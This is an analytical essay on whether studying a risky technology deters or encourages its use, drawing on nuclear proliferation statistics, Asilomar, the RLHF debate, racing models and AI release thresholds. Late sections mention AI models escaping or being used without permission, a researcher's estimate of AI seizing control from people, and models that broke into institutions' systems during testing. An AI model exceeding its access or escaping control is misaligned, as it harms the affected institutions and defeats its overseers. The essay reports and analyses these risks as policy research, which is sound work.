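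Callies's other example is South Africa, which built a small nuclear arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s, as Wellerstein recounts in *Proliferation, Nuclear*. Callies takes this to show that a state can finish developing a technology and still not deploy it. But a nuclear deterrent works without being detonated, so a government that keeps one ready has arguably deployed it already. South Africa's leaders gave up their bombs as the Cold War and white minority rule were ending, not because anyone had found a fault in the weapons. The case shows that a government can escape lock-in, but not that research deters use.

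In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. (An earlier posting of Bleek's summary gave 16 launches; deciding when exploration becomes a programme takes judgment.) About a third of the countries that explored a programme ended up with weapons, as did nearly 60 per cent of those that launched one. If use means exploding a weapon in war, one of the 31 countries has used one.

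Like Callies's own examples, these rates show only that research does not always lead to use. It may still make use more likely. Most smokers never get lung cancer, but smoking still makes it far more common. If people use 10 per cent of the technologies they study and only 1 per cent of similar ones they haven't studied, research has raised the chance of use tenfold. A low rate is also a poor answer to Andow's precautionary version of the slippery slope, because a threat can be unlikely and still credible. Both sides need to compare these cases with similar ones that had less research or none.

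### Does nuclear know-how lead to weapons?

Political scientists have attempted this comparison with countries. Their evidence, which comes from civilian nuclear work, can show whether skills, equipment and the organisations that grow up around them make weapons more likely. It cannot show whether discouraging findings deter countries from building weapons, because civilian nuclear work does not examine whether a bomb would be a bad idea.

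*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analyses more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

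A short account of Fuhrmann's later book on the blog Page 99 Test (2012) stresses that this is an average. Germany and Japan built large nuclear industries, partly with foreign help, and never actively pursued a bomb. The risk rises most when a country goes through an international crisis after receiving aid.

Other researchers reached similar results with different measures of know-how. In 2014 Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow linked weapons programmes to technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke had earlier linked such programmes to latent capacity, which they scored by how many useful assets a country had, including uranium deposits, chemical engineers and explosives specialists.

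Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, summarises this work and disputes the common belief that nuclear power leads to weapons. He lists 28 countries that inherited power reactors or at least started building them, and did not pursue a bomb between 1945 and 2009. He then looks at every country in every year from 1954 to 2000 and compares how often those with and without reactors started a weapons programme the following year.

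| | Country-years observed | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| No reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

Whether countries with nuclear energy programmes seem more likely to seek nuclear weapons depends on how a programme is defined. If reactors under construction count, the yearly chance is two and a half times as high in countries with programmes as in others. Over twenty years, the chance would be about 10 per cent, against 4 per cent for other countries. So most countries with nuclear power could forgo nuclear weapons even if nuclear power more than doubled the risk.

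The percentages are also based on few events. They imply only about 15 new weapons programmes in the whole period, four of them in countries with a reactor running or under construction. One of the four seems to be Iran's, which began while construction of its power reactor was suspended. Without Iran, the difference between the groups is no longer close to statistical significance.

Rich industrial countries are better able to build both reactors and bombs, so Miller adjusts for income and industrial capacity. After this adjustment, the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year are 1.4 times as high for a country with a nuclear energy programme as for one without. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by 7.24. Miller ran nine main models with different measures and adjustments. Nuclear energy appears to lower the odds in seven of them, but he cannot distinguish its effect from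 zero in any of the nine.

Miller's results make a very large effect of nuclear power look unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one. In the model that adjusts only for the passage of time, his estimate and its significance level imply a 95 per cent range from slightly lower odds to almost nine times the odds. He acknowledges that rare events limit his tests, but argues that a strong link should have produced large positive estimates, and most of his are small and negative.

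Success rates are just as sensitive to how a single country is classified. Of nine countries that sought weapons while they had an energy programme, four got them, compared with three of eight without one. North Korea is in the second group because its power reactor project was brief and never finished. Moving it to the first group changes the rates from 44 and 37.5 per cent to 50 and 28.5 per cent. Miller also notes that researchers have reported more than thirty statistically significant predictors of nuclear proliferation. With so few weapons programmes to explain, some of these are probably due to chance.

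Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they measure different things. Miller names 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a reactor. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) pursued weapons at some point. Fuhrmann counts these five as countries with cooperation agreements, while Miller counts them as countries without an energy programme. Both could be right if training and equipment raise the risk that a country pursues weapons and a working power industry adds little to that risk.

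Miller thinks nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. A country with reactors attracts scrutiny from inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and it has more to lose from sanctions. When he wrote, only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 ran nuclear power programmes. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly succeeded in blocking or tightening the terms of sales of sensitive fuel technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan.

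These restraints exist because officials expected civilian technology to spread nuclear weapons. Miller calls the expectation partly a "self-defeating prophecy". If he is right, the studies measure the effect of nuclear know-how while powerful governments work to contain it, and the effect could be larger for a technology that nobody polices.

Hymans (2011) argues that international cooperation on civilian nuclear technology may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. If so, researchers need to check in each case whether help adds to capability, rather than assume it does.

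### Capable states and interested states

The main dispute over these studies is whether governments acquire nuclear skills before or after they become interested in weapons.

An invented example shows how a count can mislead when the same fear leads countries both to seek nuclear training and to start weapons programmes. Of 100 countries, 20 fear a neighbour and 80 feel safe. Half of the fearful countries seek training, and so do a tenth of the safe ones. Three in ten of the fearful countries start a weapons programme, whether trained or not, and none of the safe ones do. Three of the 18 trained countries therefore start programmes (17 per cent), as do three of the 82 untrained countries (under 4 per cent). Training appears to multiply the risk more than fourfold, although it has no effect on any country's decision.

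Researchers can adjust for threats they can observe, such as a long-standing rivalry or a recent military dispute, but not for what a prime minister privately wants. If they adjust for too much, they may also hide a real effect. Miller leaves treaty membership and sensitive foreign assistance out of his main models because an energy programme might lead to weapons through them.

Dates help show whether power reactors led countries to pursue weapons. Miller finds only five countries whose energy programme came before their pursuit of weapons: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina had a reactor running when that pursuit began, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan started building power reactors after their weapons programmes had begun. Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia had also considered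 weapons before they had energy programmes.

This makes it unlikely that governments often get the idea of building a bomb from power stations. The dates are less informative about Fuhrmann's broader claim, because a country can receive training and research reactors long before it gets a power station, or without ever getting one.

Iran clearly had some of the capability before it began its weapons programme. In the 1960s the United States, then an ally, supplied it with a research reactor and small "hot cells", which are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material. A revolution in 1979 brought a hostile government to power, and Iran began the weapons programme during the war with Iraq that followed. The later government had not asked for the American equipment, so its ambitions can't explain why Iran had it.

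A better statistical test would use many cases like this, in which a supplier offered help for its own reasons, such as winning an ally. If those recipients also pursued weapons more often, a prior interest in weapons would be unlikely to explain why they had the know-how. On present evidence, know-how probably helps governments that already have a motive, which fits Fuhrmann's finding about security threats. There is much less evidence that it creates the motive.

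### Technologies that people turned down

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, has studied three of these cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

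According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of the cost. Those with the most to gain have not pursued it, saying that nobody has done enough research on whether it is feasible and safe. Opponents of experiments also point out that nobody has shown it to be safe, but their opposition is a large part of why that evidence is missing.

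If governments hold back because they know too little, research would remove an obstacle to use, as critics fear. But a government that says it is waiting for research may have other reasons for doing nothing. The harm from warming is still fairly small, as AI Impacts acknowledges, so the lack of deployment so far is not surprising.

Nuclear power shows that restricting use can also hold back development. At first, the cost of a new plant fell by a steady fraction with each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants built, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply and safely. Nuclear power therefore stayed expensive, which became another reason not to build it. Hughes described electricity systems gaining momentum as they grew, and a slowdown can apparently reinforce itself in a similar way.

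Ethics boards held back challenge trials. Companies ran no challenge trial of a covid vaccine until several vaccines had passed ordinary trials and won approval, although earlier challenge trials might have saved many thousands of lives. A board takes the blame if it approves a trial that goes badly, but gets little credit for one that goes well and answers to nobody for refusing a good one. This makes a board very good at resisting pressure from people with a stake in a technology, but also likely to stop sound projects along with harmful ones.

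AI Impacts acknowledges that the weakest point in all three cases is the difficulty of telling who was tempted. Benefits worth a trillion dollars to the world may be worth little to the company or government that would have to act. For example, it isn't clear that Pfizer would have earned more by finishing its vaccine two months earlier. If nobody stood to gain much, the cases don't show that people can resist a technology they badly want.

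The group also chose its cases because people had resisted the technology. Cases chosen this way can suggest how restraint works, but not how often it happens. Norms against breaking safety rules were strong in nuclear power and in medicine, for example, but they may have been just as strong around technologies that people adopted anyway. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023) lists other candidates that the group has not yet investigated, including nuclear explosions in construction and biological weapons. To learn why people resist some technologies and not others, the group would also need a list of equally tempting technologies that people did use.

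### The cases that go missing

Ordinary history tends to have the opposite bias, because historians write more about technologies that were used, which changed something and left records. Suppose people study 100 technologies and use 30 of them, and historians write about 80 per cent of the used ones but only 20 per cent of the dropped ones. They then describe 24 used technologies and 14 dropped ones. A reader who counts these will conclude that research leads to use 63 per cent of the time (24 of 38), when the true rate is 30 per cent.

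Anyone who knew the two recording rates could correct the error by dividing 24 by 0.8 and 14 by 0.2. In practice nobody knows these rates, and the result depends heavily on them. If historians recorded 40 per cent of the dropped technologies instead of 20, the books would include 28 of them, and the true rate of 30 per cent would appear to be 46 per cent.

Even a perfect count would not show what effect the research had. Nearly every technology needs some research before anyone can use it, so a historian who starts from technologies in use will almost always find research behind them. Miller makes the same point about the nuclear bomb. Building one requires nuclear knowledge, so testing whether such knowledge in general is associated with weapons would be "close to tautological". Comparing cases with different amounts or kinds of research is more informative.

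Secrecy makes any count less reliable. In 1983 the CIA found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq", although Iraq was trying to acquire the means to enrich uranium. American intelligence agencies noticed North Korea's reactor in 1982, two years after construction began, and were not convinced until 1989 that the country wanted weapons. A scholar counting weapons programmes in 1985 could easily have missed both.

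Secrecy can also distort comparisons between groups. Foreign agencies watch reactors closely, so they are more likely to notice a weapons programme in a country with nuclear power than in one without. That would make reactors and weapons look more closely connected than they are. Miller finds little connection despite this bias, which slightly strengthens his case.

A count also has to stop on some date, and abandoned projects can be revived later. Suppose every dropped technology has a 3 per cent chance of revival each year. After five years about 14 per cent will have returned, and after thirty years about 60 per cent. The share of technologies that research seems to have stopped therefore depends on how long ago people dropped them. In 2015 a researcher could reasonably have listed both ocean iron fertilisation and British research on solar geoengineering as abandoned. Bleek's count of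 ten nuclear-armed states may not be final either. After Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center warned that several trends are "reviving the possibility of a world with more nuclear-armed states".

### Evidence that a finding stopped a programme

A historian can sometimes learn more about cause and effect from one well-documented programme than from a long list of cases. To show that a finding stopped the programme, the historian would want to know when the decision came, what the decision-makers wrote at the time, and what happened in a similar programme without the finding.

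A finding that came after a decision can't have caused it. A finding that came before is only weak evidence of a cause, because research programmes produce disappointing results so often that almost any cancellation will follow one. Documents are more useful, particularly private ones in which a supporter of the project changes sides because of a result. Public announcements are less reliable, because a government can cite a scientific finding to hide a political motive, or a political reason to hide a scientific one.

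Some invented numbers show how much the two kinds of evidence differ. Suppose a historian initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a finding ended a certain programme. If a finding did end it, a bad result must have come first, but a bad result would also have come first in 90 per cent of programmes that ended for other reasons. Discovering one therefore raises the historian's estimate only from 30 to 32 per cent. Now suppose that private minutes citing the finding as decisive survive in 60 per cent of the cases where it was decisive, and in 5 per cent of the others. Discovering such minutes raises the estimate from 30 to 84 per cent.

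Comparing matched cases comes closest to showing what would have happened without the bad news. Ideally, two similar programmes would be run by similar people, and only one would produce the bad news. If that one stopped and the other continued, the news probably mattered. Such pairs are rare, partly because rival programmes watch each other and share their results.

| | American nuclear canal | Plowshare as a whole | American biological weapons |
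|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Commissioners turned against the method after surveyors found unstable rock | Work continued for years after the worst fallout | Review began for political reasons after successful trials |
| Documents | Strong: records of the commission's meetings | Mixed: they support several causes | Strong, but they point mostly to other causes |
| Matched case | None for the finding itself | Soviet programme, a loose match | Soviet programme, a loose match |
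| Evidence that findings stopped it | Good | Moderate for crater tests, weak for the rest | Weak |

The nuclear canal is the best of these cases because several commissioners had wanted nuclear digging to succeed and, according to the record, changed their minds because of evidence about the ground. The commission also thought the political obstacles could probably be overcome, so its technical objection is less likely to have been a cover for a political one.

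The AEC had the same evidence about the rock as the American commissioners and still favoured the plan, and Soviet planners kept their own canal plan after their test trench slumped. These cases suggest that it matters who receives a bad finding. But because both groups had one, the cases can't show what the commissioners would have done without a bad finding. Learning that would require a similar commission whose surveyors had found firm rock.

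The evidence for Plowshare as a whole is good only in places. A US government account links the end of the crater tests to the fallout from Schooner, and the dates are consistent with this. The programme then lasted almost nine more years and ended for several reasons. Some of these reasons came from research, but no document attributes the closure to a single finding.

The biological weapons case gives the weakest support for the idea that research deters use. Its records are excellent, but they point to political and strategic motives rather than to any fault that research uncovered. The trials may still have encouraged Nixon to renounce the weapons by proving them effective, but the evidence linking that argument to Nixon is mainly Meselson's recollection and Tucker's later judgement.

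The same records are much better evidence about the momentum of research programmes. Nixon ended a long-established programme within seven months of the request for a review, against the wishes of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A programme's supporters can evidently lose quickly, at least when a president has reasons to overrule them and another weapon to rely on.

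## Whether making a technology safer makes its use likelier

Nobody knew how to solve the problem of unstable rock along the American canal route. Engineers can solve many other problems, and then discovering them only delays a technology. After the Sedan explosion spread fallout across the United States, Livermore continued to pursue nuclear digging and spent years developing a cleaner explosive.

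Research that reduces a technology's risks removes reasons to avoid using it, and people often fund the research for that purpose. The same project may also give people reasons to avoid the technology by finding risks, since engineers have to know about a fault before they can repair it. Whether any extra use is a problem depends on how much use grows and how much risk remains.

### How much extra use cancels the gain

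Risk compensation means using a technology more often or less carefully because it has become safer. Suppose people use a technology ten times a year, with a 2 per cent chance of an accident each time, and research then halves that chance to 1 per cent.

| | Uses per year | Risk per use | Expected accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 10 | 2% | 0.20 |
| After, if use grows by half | 15 | 1% | 0.15 |
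| After, if use doubles | 20 | 1% | 0.20 |
| After, if use grows two and a half times | 25 | 1% | 0.25 |

Accidents increase only if use grows by a larger factor than the risk per use falls. If everyone had avoided the technology before, any use brings more accidents. But the extra use may be worth the extra accidents. In the last row, 15 extra uses bring 0.05 extra accidents, or one for every 300 extra uses. People would accept that rate for many medicines, but not for something that could kill millions.

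Humphry Davy and George Stephenson each invented a safety lamp for miners in 1815, after methane explosions had killed many miners in north-east England. James (2015), in *Safety Underground*, explains that the lamps also let owners work deeper seams, where there was more methane, so output grew. Deaths per million tons of coal fell steeply after 1815. That rate alone can't show whether fewer miners died, because the total also depends on how much coal they dug.

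The idea of risk compensation became prominent through research on car safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American safety standards had achieved nothing overall because people drove more aggressively in safer cars. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, says later work proved his results wrong. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020) examined systematic reviews of cycle and ski helmets, circumcision and drugs to prevent HIV, and the HPV vaccine. None found that protection made people take more risks overall, and vaccinated people were less likely to have unprotected sex. Evidence on driving is still contested. Individual studies do find some compensation. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one in which men, but not women, cycled faster in helmets.

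These studies make it unlikely that ordinary people routinely cancel out the benefits of protection. They are less informative about governments and companies, which may calculate a risk before deciding whether to use a technology. Governments and companies may also be competing with rivals for control of a market or a battlefield, a pressure that cyclists wearing helmets don't usually face.

### When two rivals are racing

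*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states racing to use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge grows by chance through three levels. In every round, each state can wait or try to use the technology. A state at the middle level can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. At the top level, the technology is safe and certain to work, which gives both states a reason to wait.

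A disaster harms each side by 1, winning does no harm, and losing harms the loser by *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how hostile the rivals are. Both sides would therefore rather lose than suffer a disaster, but a hostile state finds losing almost as bad.

The model's equations show how making a technology safer can make disaster more likely. With the settings that Stafford and colleagues use for two of their charts, the weaker version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time a state uses it. The table gives the chance of disaster in a race that starts with one side ahead, for three levels of risk from the most powerful version.

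| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | Total risk, moderate hostility (*e* = 0.3) | Total risk, strong hostility (*e* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

When hostility is moderate and the powerful version carries a 25 per cent risk, both states wait while one is ahead, and use only the weaker version if they draw level. Cutting the risk to 15 per cent makes the powerful version attractive enough that both states use the best version they have from the start. This makes the race four times as likely to end in disaster, even though the technology is safer. Strongly hostile states would use the powerful version even at 25 per cent, so they get the full benefit of the lower risk.

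Better safety knowledge therefore raises the total risk only under certain conditions. The rivals must be holding back from their most powerful version because it is dangerous. The improvement must be large enough to make them start using that version, but too small to offset the risk this adds. A fairly safe weaker version must also exist, and it must work moderately well, so that the states can fall back on it but still have reason to want something stronger. Low hostility makes the problem more likely, because cautious rivals are more likely to have been holding back. The table also assumes that research leaves the risk of the weaker version unchanged, whereas real safety research might make both versions safer.

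A full reversal may be rare. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a related model that Trager, Stafford and Dafoe built with two others. In that model, competition can cancel out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but a rise in risk is an edge case, "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins. Companies that are already pushing performance as far as they can are unable to push it further when safety improves, so the improvement makes them safer. Safety research may therefore do the most good among the least careful users.

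Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results with rival powers until the improvement is large. Researchers could also work on a less powerful version of the technology, so that states have a safer substitute. Both suggestions assume that researchers can tell how cautious the rivals are and how much a finding will change their behaviour, which is hard to know from inside a laboratory.

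### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with bacterial genes. The plans raised the possibility of putting the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack heard about the plans while teaching a course that Berg's student attended, and he telephoned Berg to object. In *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022), he recalls fearing that the experiment might cause cancer in people.

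In July 1974 Berg and other American scientists publicly asked their colleagues to pause two kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind would spread genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that can copy itself. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that scientists everywhere observed the pause.

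The following February, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume their experiments under strict rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the main principle as matching each experiment's containment to its estimated risk. Some containment was physical, such as secure laboratories. The biologist Sydney Brenner also pressed for biological containment, using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive if they escaped. One group worked late into the night to design a safer virus for carrying genes, so that the experiments could go ahead.

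Nobody knew how risky recombinant DNA experiments were, and Fredrickson (1991) points out in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that finding out would require the experiments scientists had restricted. At the NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin later put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. In 1977 a conference at Falmouth concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut germ. The rules became much looser from the end of 1978, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

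Berg and Singer think this reassurance was justified. Scientists began with strict rules and relaxed them as they learned more. By 1995 they had carried out millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health.

A critic can interpret the same events as self-interested scientists eroding caution, since most of the people who judged the risk wanted to do the research. At Asilomar, James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, called for an end to the pause, and Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. The group Science for the People wrote to the meeting that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely and that the public must take part, but the meeting never formally discussed the letter. The organisers deliberately left ethics off the agenda. Berg and Singer, who helped organise the meeting, later counted avoiding restrictive national laws among its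 successes.

The evidence on safety is reassuring. The researchers could test whether altered bacteria infected mice, and any serious hazard could have appeared during the decades of use that followed. But this does not show that the procedure was sound. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it relaxed the rules, says that nobody should judge Asilomar by the absence of harm since then. The evidence came out as the scientists hoped, so we can't tell from this case whether they would have kept the restrictions if it had come out badly. Mirror life is better evidence on that point, because scientists gave up work they had wanted to do.

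By 1977, raising the alarm had also drawn Berg into two years of public quarrels. That year, according to Distillations, he told a television interviewer that it had been the right thing to do at the time, but that he did not know whether he would do it again. If scientists get into more trouble for finding risks than for reducing them, fewer will look for risks.

### Training AI models from human feedback

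AI researchers have also disagreed about a safety technique that made a better product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017, as a first step towards harder problems in making AI systems do what people want. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

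Critics said that RLHF had made chatbots commercially viable and sped up the race to build more powerful models. Christiano replied in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that researchers could not make much progress on harder problems without first trying the basic solution and seeing where it failed. He also argued that companies would have adopted the technique anyway, or used cruder methods that worked nearly as well. In his view, holding it back would have hidden how capable the models were, and progress might then have come in a more sudden jump.

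Christiano roughly estimated the harm. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some early training of language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. One critic thought ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI research as $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure after learning that the critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. He thought such an increase in investment, of 2 to 5 per cent, might bring powerful AI forward by a week or two, and that the whole ChatGPT release might bring it forward by one to four weeks. The critic replied that this money would go more directly into building powerful AI than most investment, and would do perhaps three to five times as much harm.

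They disagreed mainly about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success largely to its free and convenient chat window, and thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic called it commercially unviable. The comparison is weak evidence, because the claim that Microsoft trained the chatbot without RLHF was an outsider's guess.

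Another commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano replied that most research matters by making things happen sooner. That is fair, but the same reasoning applies to the harm. The work was worthwhile if bringing RLHF forward helped safety researchers more than it helped the race, and neither side measured whether it did.

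The chatbot boom has since happened, so holding back RLHF is no longer an option. The debate is now about what developers do with better safety methods. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a developer who will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. If a safety method improves so that it sacrifices less usefulness, that developer can get more safety within the same limit. The post also argues that faster progress can help, because a well-meaning developer with a bigger lead can take more precautions. It adds that this effect is weaker than it sounds, since advances spread between companies through products, new staff, conversation and hacking.

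This gives Christiano's side some support, but only for developers who want to use their advantage to improve safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which unsafe development was faster. Players who were behind were more likely to choose it, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. The experiment did not test what happens when safety becomes easier to achieve, but it suggests that a company's position in the race affects how it would use that gain.

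### Safeguards as a condition of release

AI companies have since written safeguards into their rules for releasing models. Many of their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards, delay or stop. A developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold once its safeguards are good enough. These safeguards might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse and protecting the model from theft. Developers therefore rely on safeguards research to release their most capable models.

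Making a technology's use likelier can be the purpose of a safety rule. Drug companies run trials so that they can sell drugs, and few people think worse of the trials for it. An AI developer has a strong commercial reason to pay for a model's safeguards if it can release the model once it is safe, but little reason if it can never release it. Refusing to release the model would also deprive people of its useful abilities. If a rival is about to release a similar model with weaker safeguards, releasing a better-protected one may reduce harmful use by drawing customers away from the rival.

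A rule that allows release once safeguards are "good enough" is flawed if it considers only the safeguards and not the harm that remains. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to misuse a model, and 2 per cent get past the safeguards, so 20 succeed. The developer halves the failure rate to 1 per cent and then opens the model to many more people, which brings 3,000 attempts. Now 30 succeed, even though the safeguards are better. A sensible threshold would limit the expected harm from the whole release, including misuse by the extra users.

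Repeated testing creates another weakness, because a developer can keep testing new versions until one passes by luck. Suppose inadequate safeguards have a 10 per cent chance of passing a test. If a developer tries up to seven inadequate versions and releases the first that passes, the chance that one gets through is about 52 per cent, even if each test is conducted honestly. A second, independent test of any version that passes would cut the chance to about 7 per cent.

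In a Redwood Research post, one researcher doubts that companies' own risk estimates would be reliable enough for a rule that sets a maximum risk. The researcher expects companies to run a risk of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent a year that AI systems seize control from people. A government that believed such figures would do something far more drastic than set a limit, so a company that claimed to be under the limit would almost certainly have misjudged the risk. Even if these figures are wrong, a company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to find its safeguards sufficient. The researcher prefers methods that outsiders can check and that work even if the company isn't sincerely trying.

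A release rule also does nothing about danger before release. A commenter on the Redwood post notes that companies often test model versions that never refuse requests, sometimes with limited monitoring. Better hacking skills make such a model more likely to escape or be used without permission. Safeguards for customers don't address this, so a developer may need to meet some conditions before training or internal use.

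In the race model, a modest safety improvement can do net harm when competitors are cautious. A developer that obeys its own threshold is cautious in this sense, because it is holding back an AI model it considers dangerous. It should therefore require a large, well-tested reduction in risk before releasing anything, and should be able to withdraw the AI model if the safeguards fail. It can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers. But if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make the AI model work, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

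## When AI developers have held back because of test results

Since 2025, AI companies have restricted, delayed or cancelled several models after worrying test results. These decisions are the fastest-growing source of evidence on whether studying a dangerous ability restrains its use, because a company can test a model, find a problem and respond within weeks. Project Plowshare, by contrast, continued for fifteen years after fallout from its Sedan test reached Utah.

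### From a task to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a feared harm, such as a criminal using a model to break into a power company. Testers can't stage the harm, so they choose tasks that resemble parts of it. For hacking, they might ask the model to attack practice systems or find unknown flaws in real software. For biology, they might ask it questions that specialists find hard, or compare how well people plan laboratory work with and without the model.

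The score depends heavily on how testers run the test. Suppose a model completes a difficult attack in 5 per cent of attempts. Testers who allow one attempt will usually see it fail, but with fifty independent attempts it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Giving the model better tools can also raise its score, and a model that refuses dangerous requests may look less able than it is.

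Companies usually describe their capability thresholds in words. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No single test measures this, so staff must judge from several test scores whether a model has reached the level.

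Tests are better at clearing a model than at proving it dangerous. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous ability, and 95 per cent of those models pass a set of fairly easy tasks, but so do 30 per cent of the others. A model that fails the tasks has less than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, while one that passes has only a 26 per cent chance. This is why companies so often announce that they "cannot rule out" an ability. A company that acts on that finding will often restrict harmless models, which may be sensible if the possible harm is large enough.

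The company then decides whether to go ahead, add safeguards, wait or stop. It has usually set the threshold, run most of the tests and judged the results itself, much as the AEC promoted and regulated nuclear digging. It can also change the rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under European law, describes the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach and says the company will keep developing it.

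### Testing something that already exists

A company that has paid to train a model will normally release it, so *u*, the chance of use without research, is close to one. Tests can therefore lower the chance of release but can hardly raise it, unless a rule requires them before release. Research can deter use much more easily in AI than in solar geoengineering, which nobody can yet deploy at scale.

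But even when a developer holds back a release, its staff may already be using the model to write code or help build its successor. The model could also be stolen. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model, whereas someone who stole a report on the Sedan nuclear test would still have needed a nuclear explosive.

Testing can also cause harm directly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they had inadvertently broken into the systems of several institutions while testing their models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). One of the institutions was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. Gain-of-function research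 has a similar problem, since an experiment meant to reveal a danger can create it.

Competitors are also close behind. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, one company's restraint can delay an ability only briefly unless others hold back too. By contrast, the scientists who gave up on mirror cells had few competitors and expected to be at least a decade from success.

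Adding safeguards, delaying a model and abandoning it are very different responses, and companies have mostly chosen the first two.

| Decision | What the company did | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Added safeguards | No delay announced |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | Added safeguards | No delay announced |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Restricted access | No fixed end date |
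| Astra (OpenAI, August 2026) | Delayed parts of the work and added safeguards | Several weeks |
| Frontier training (OpenAI, August and September 2026) | Paused some training, twice | About two weeks, then eleven days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Abandoned the release | Permanently, for that version |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, October 2026) | Removed hacking material from training | Permanently, unless users retrain it |
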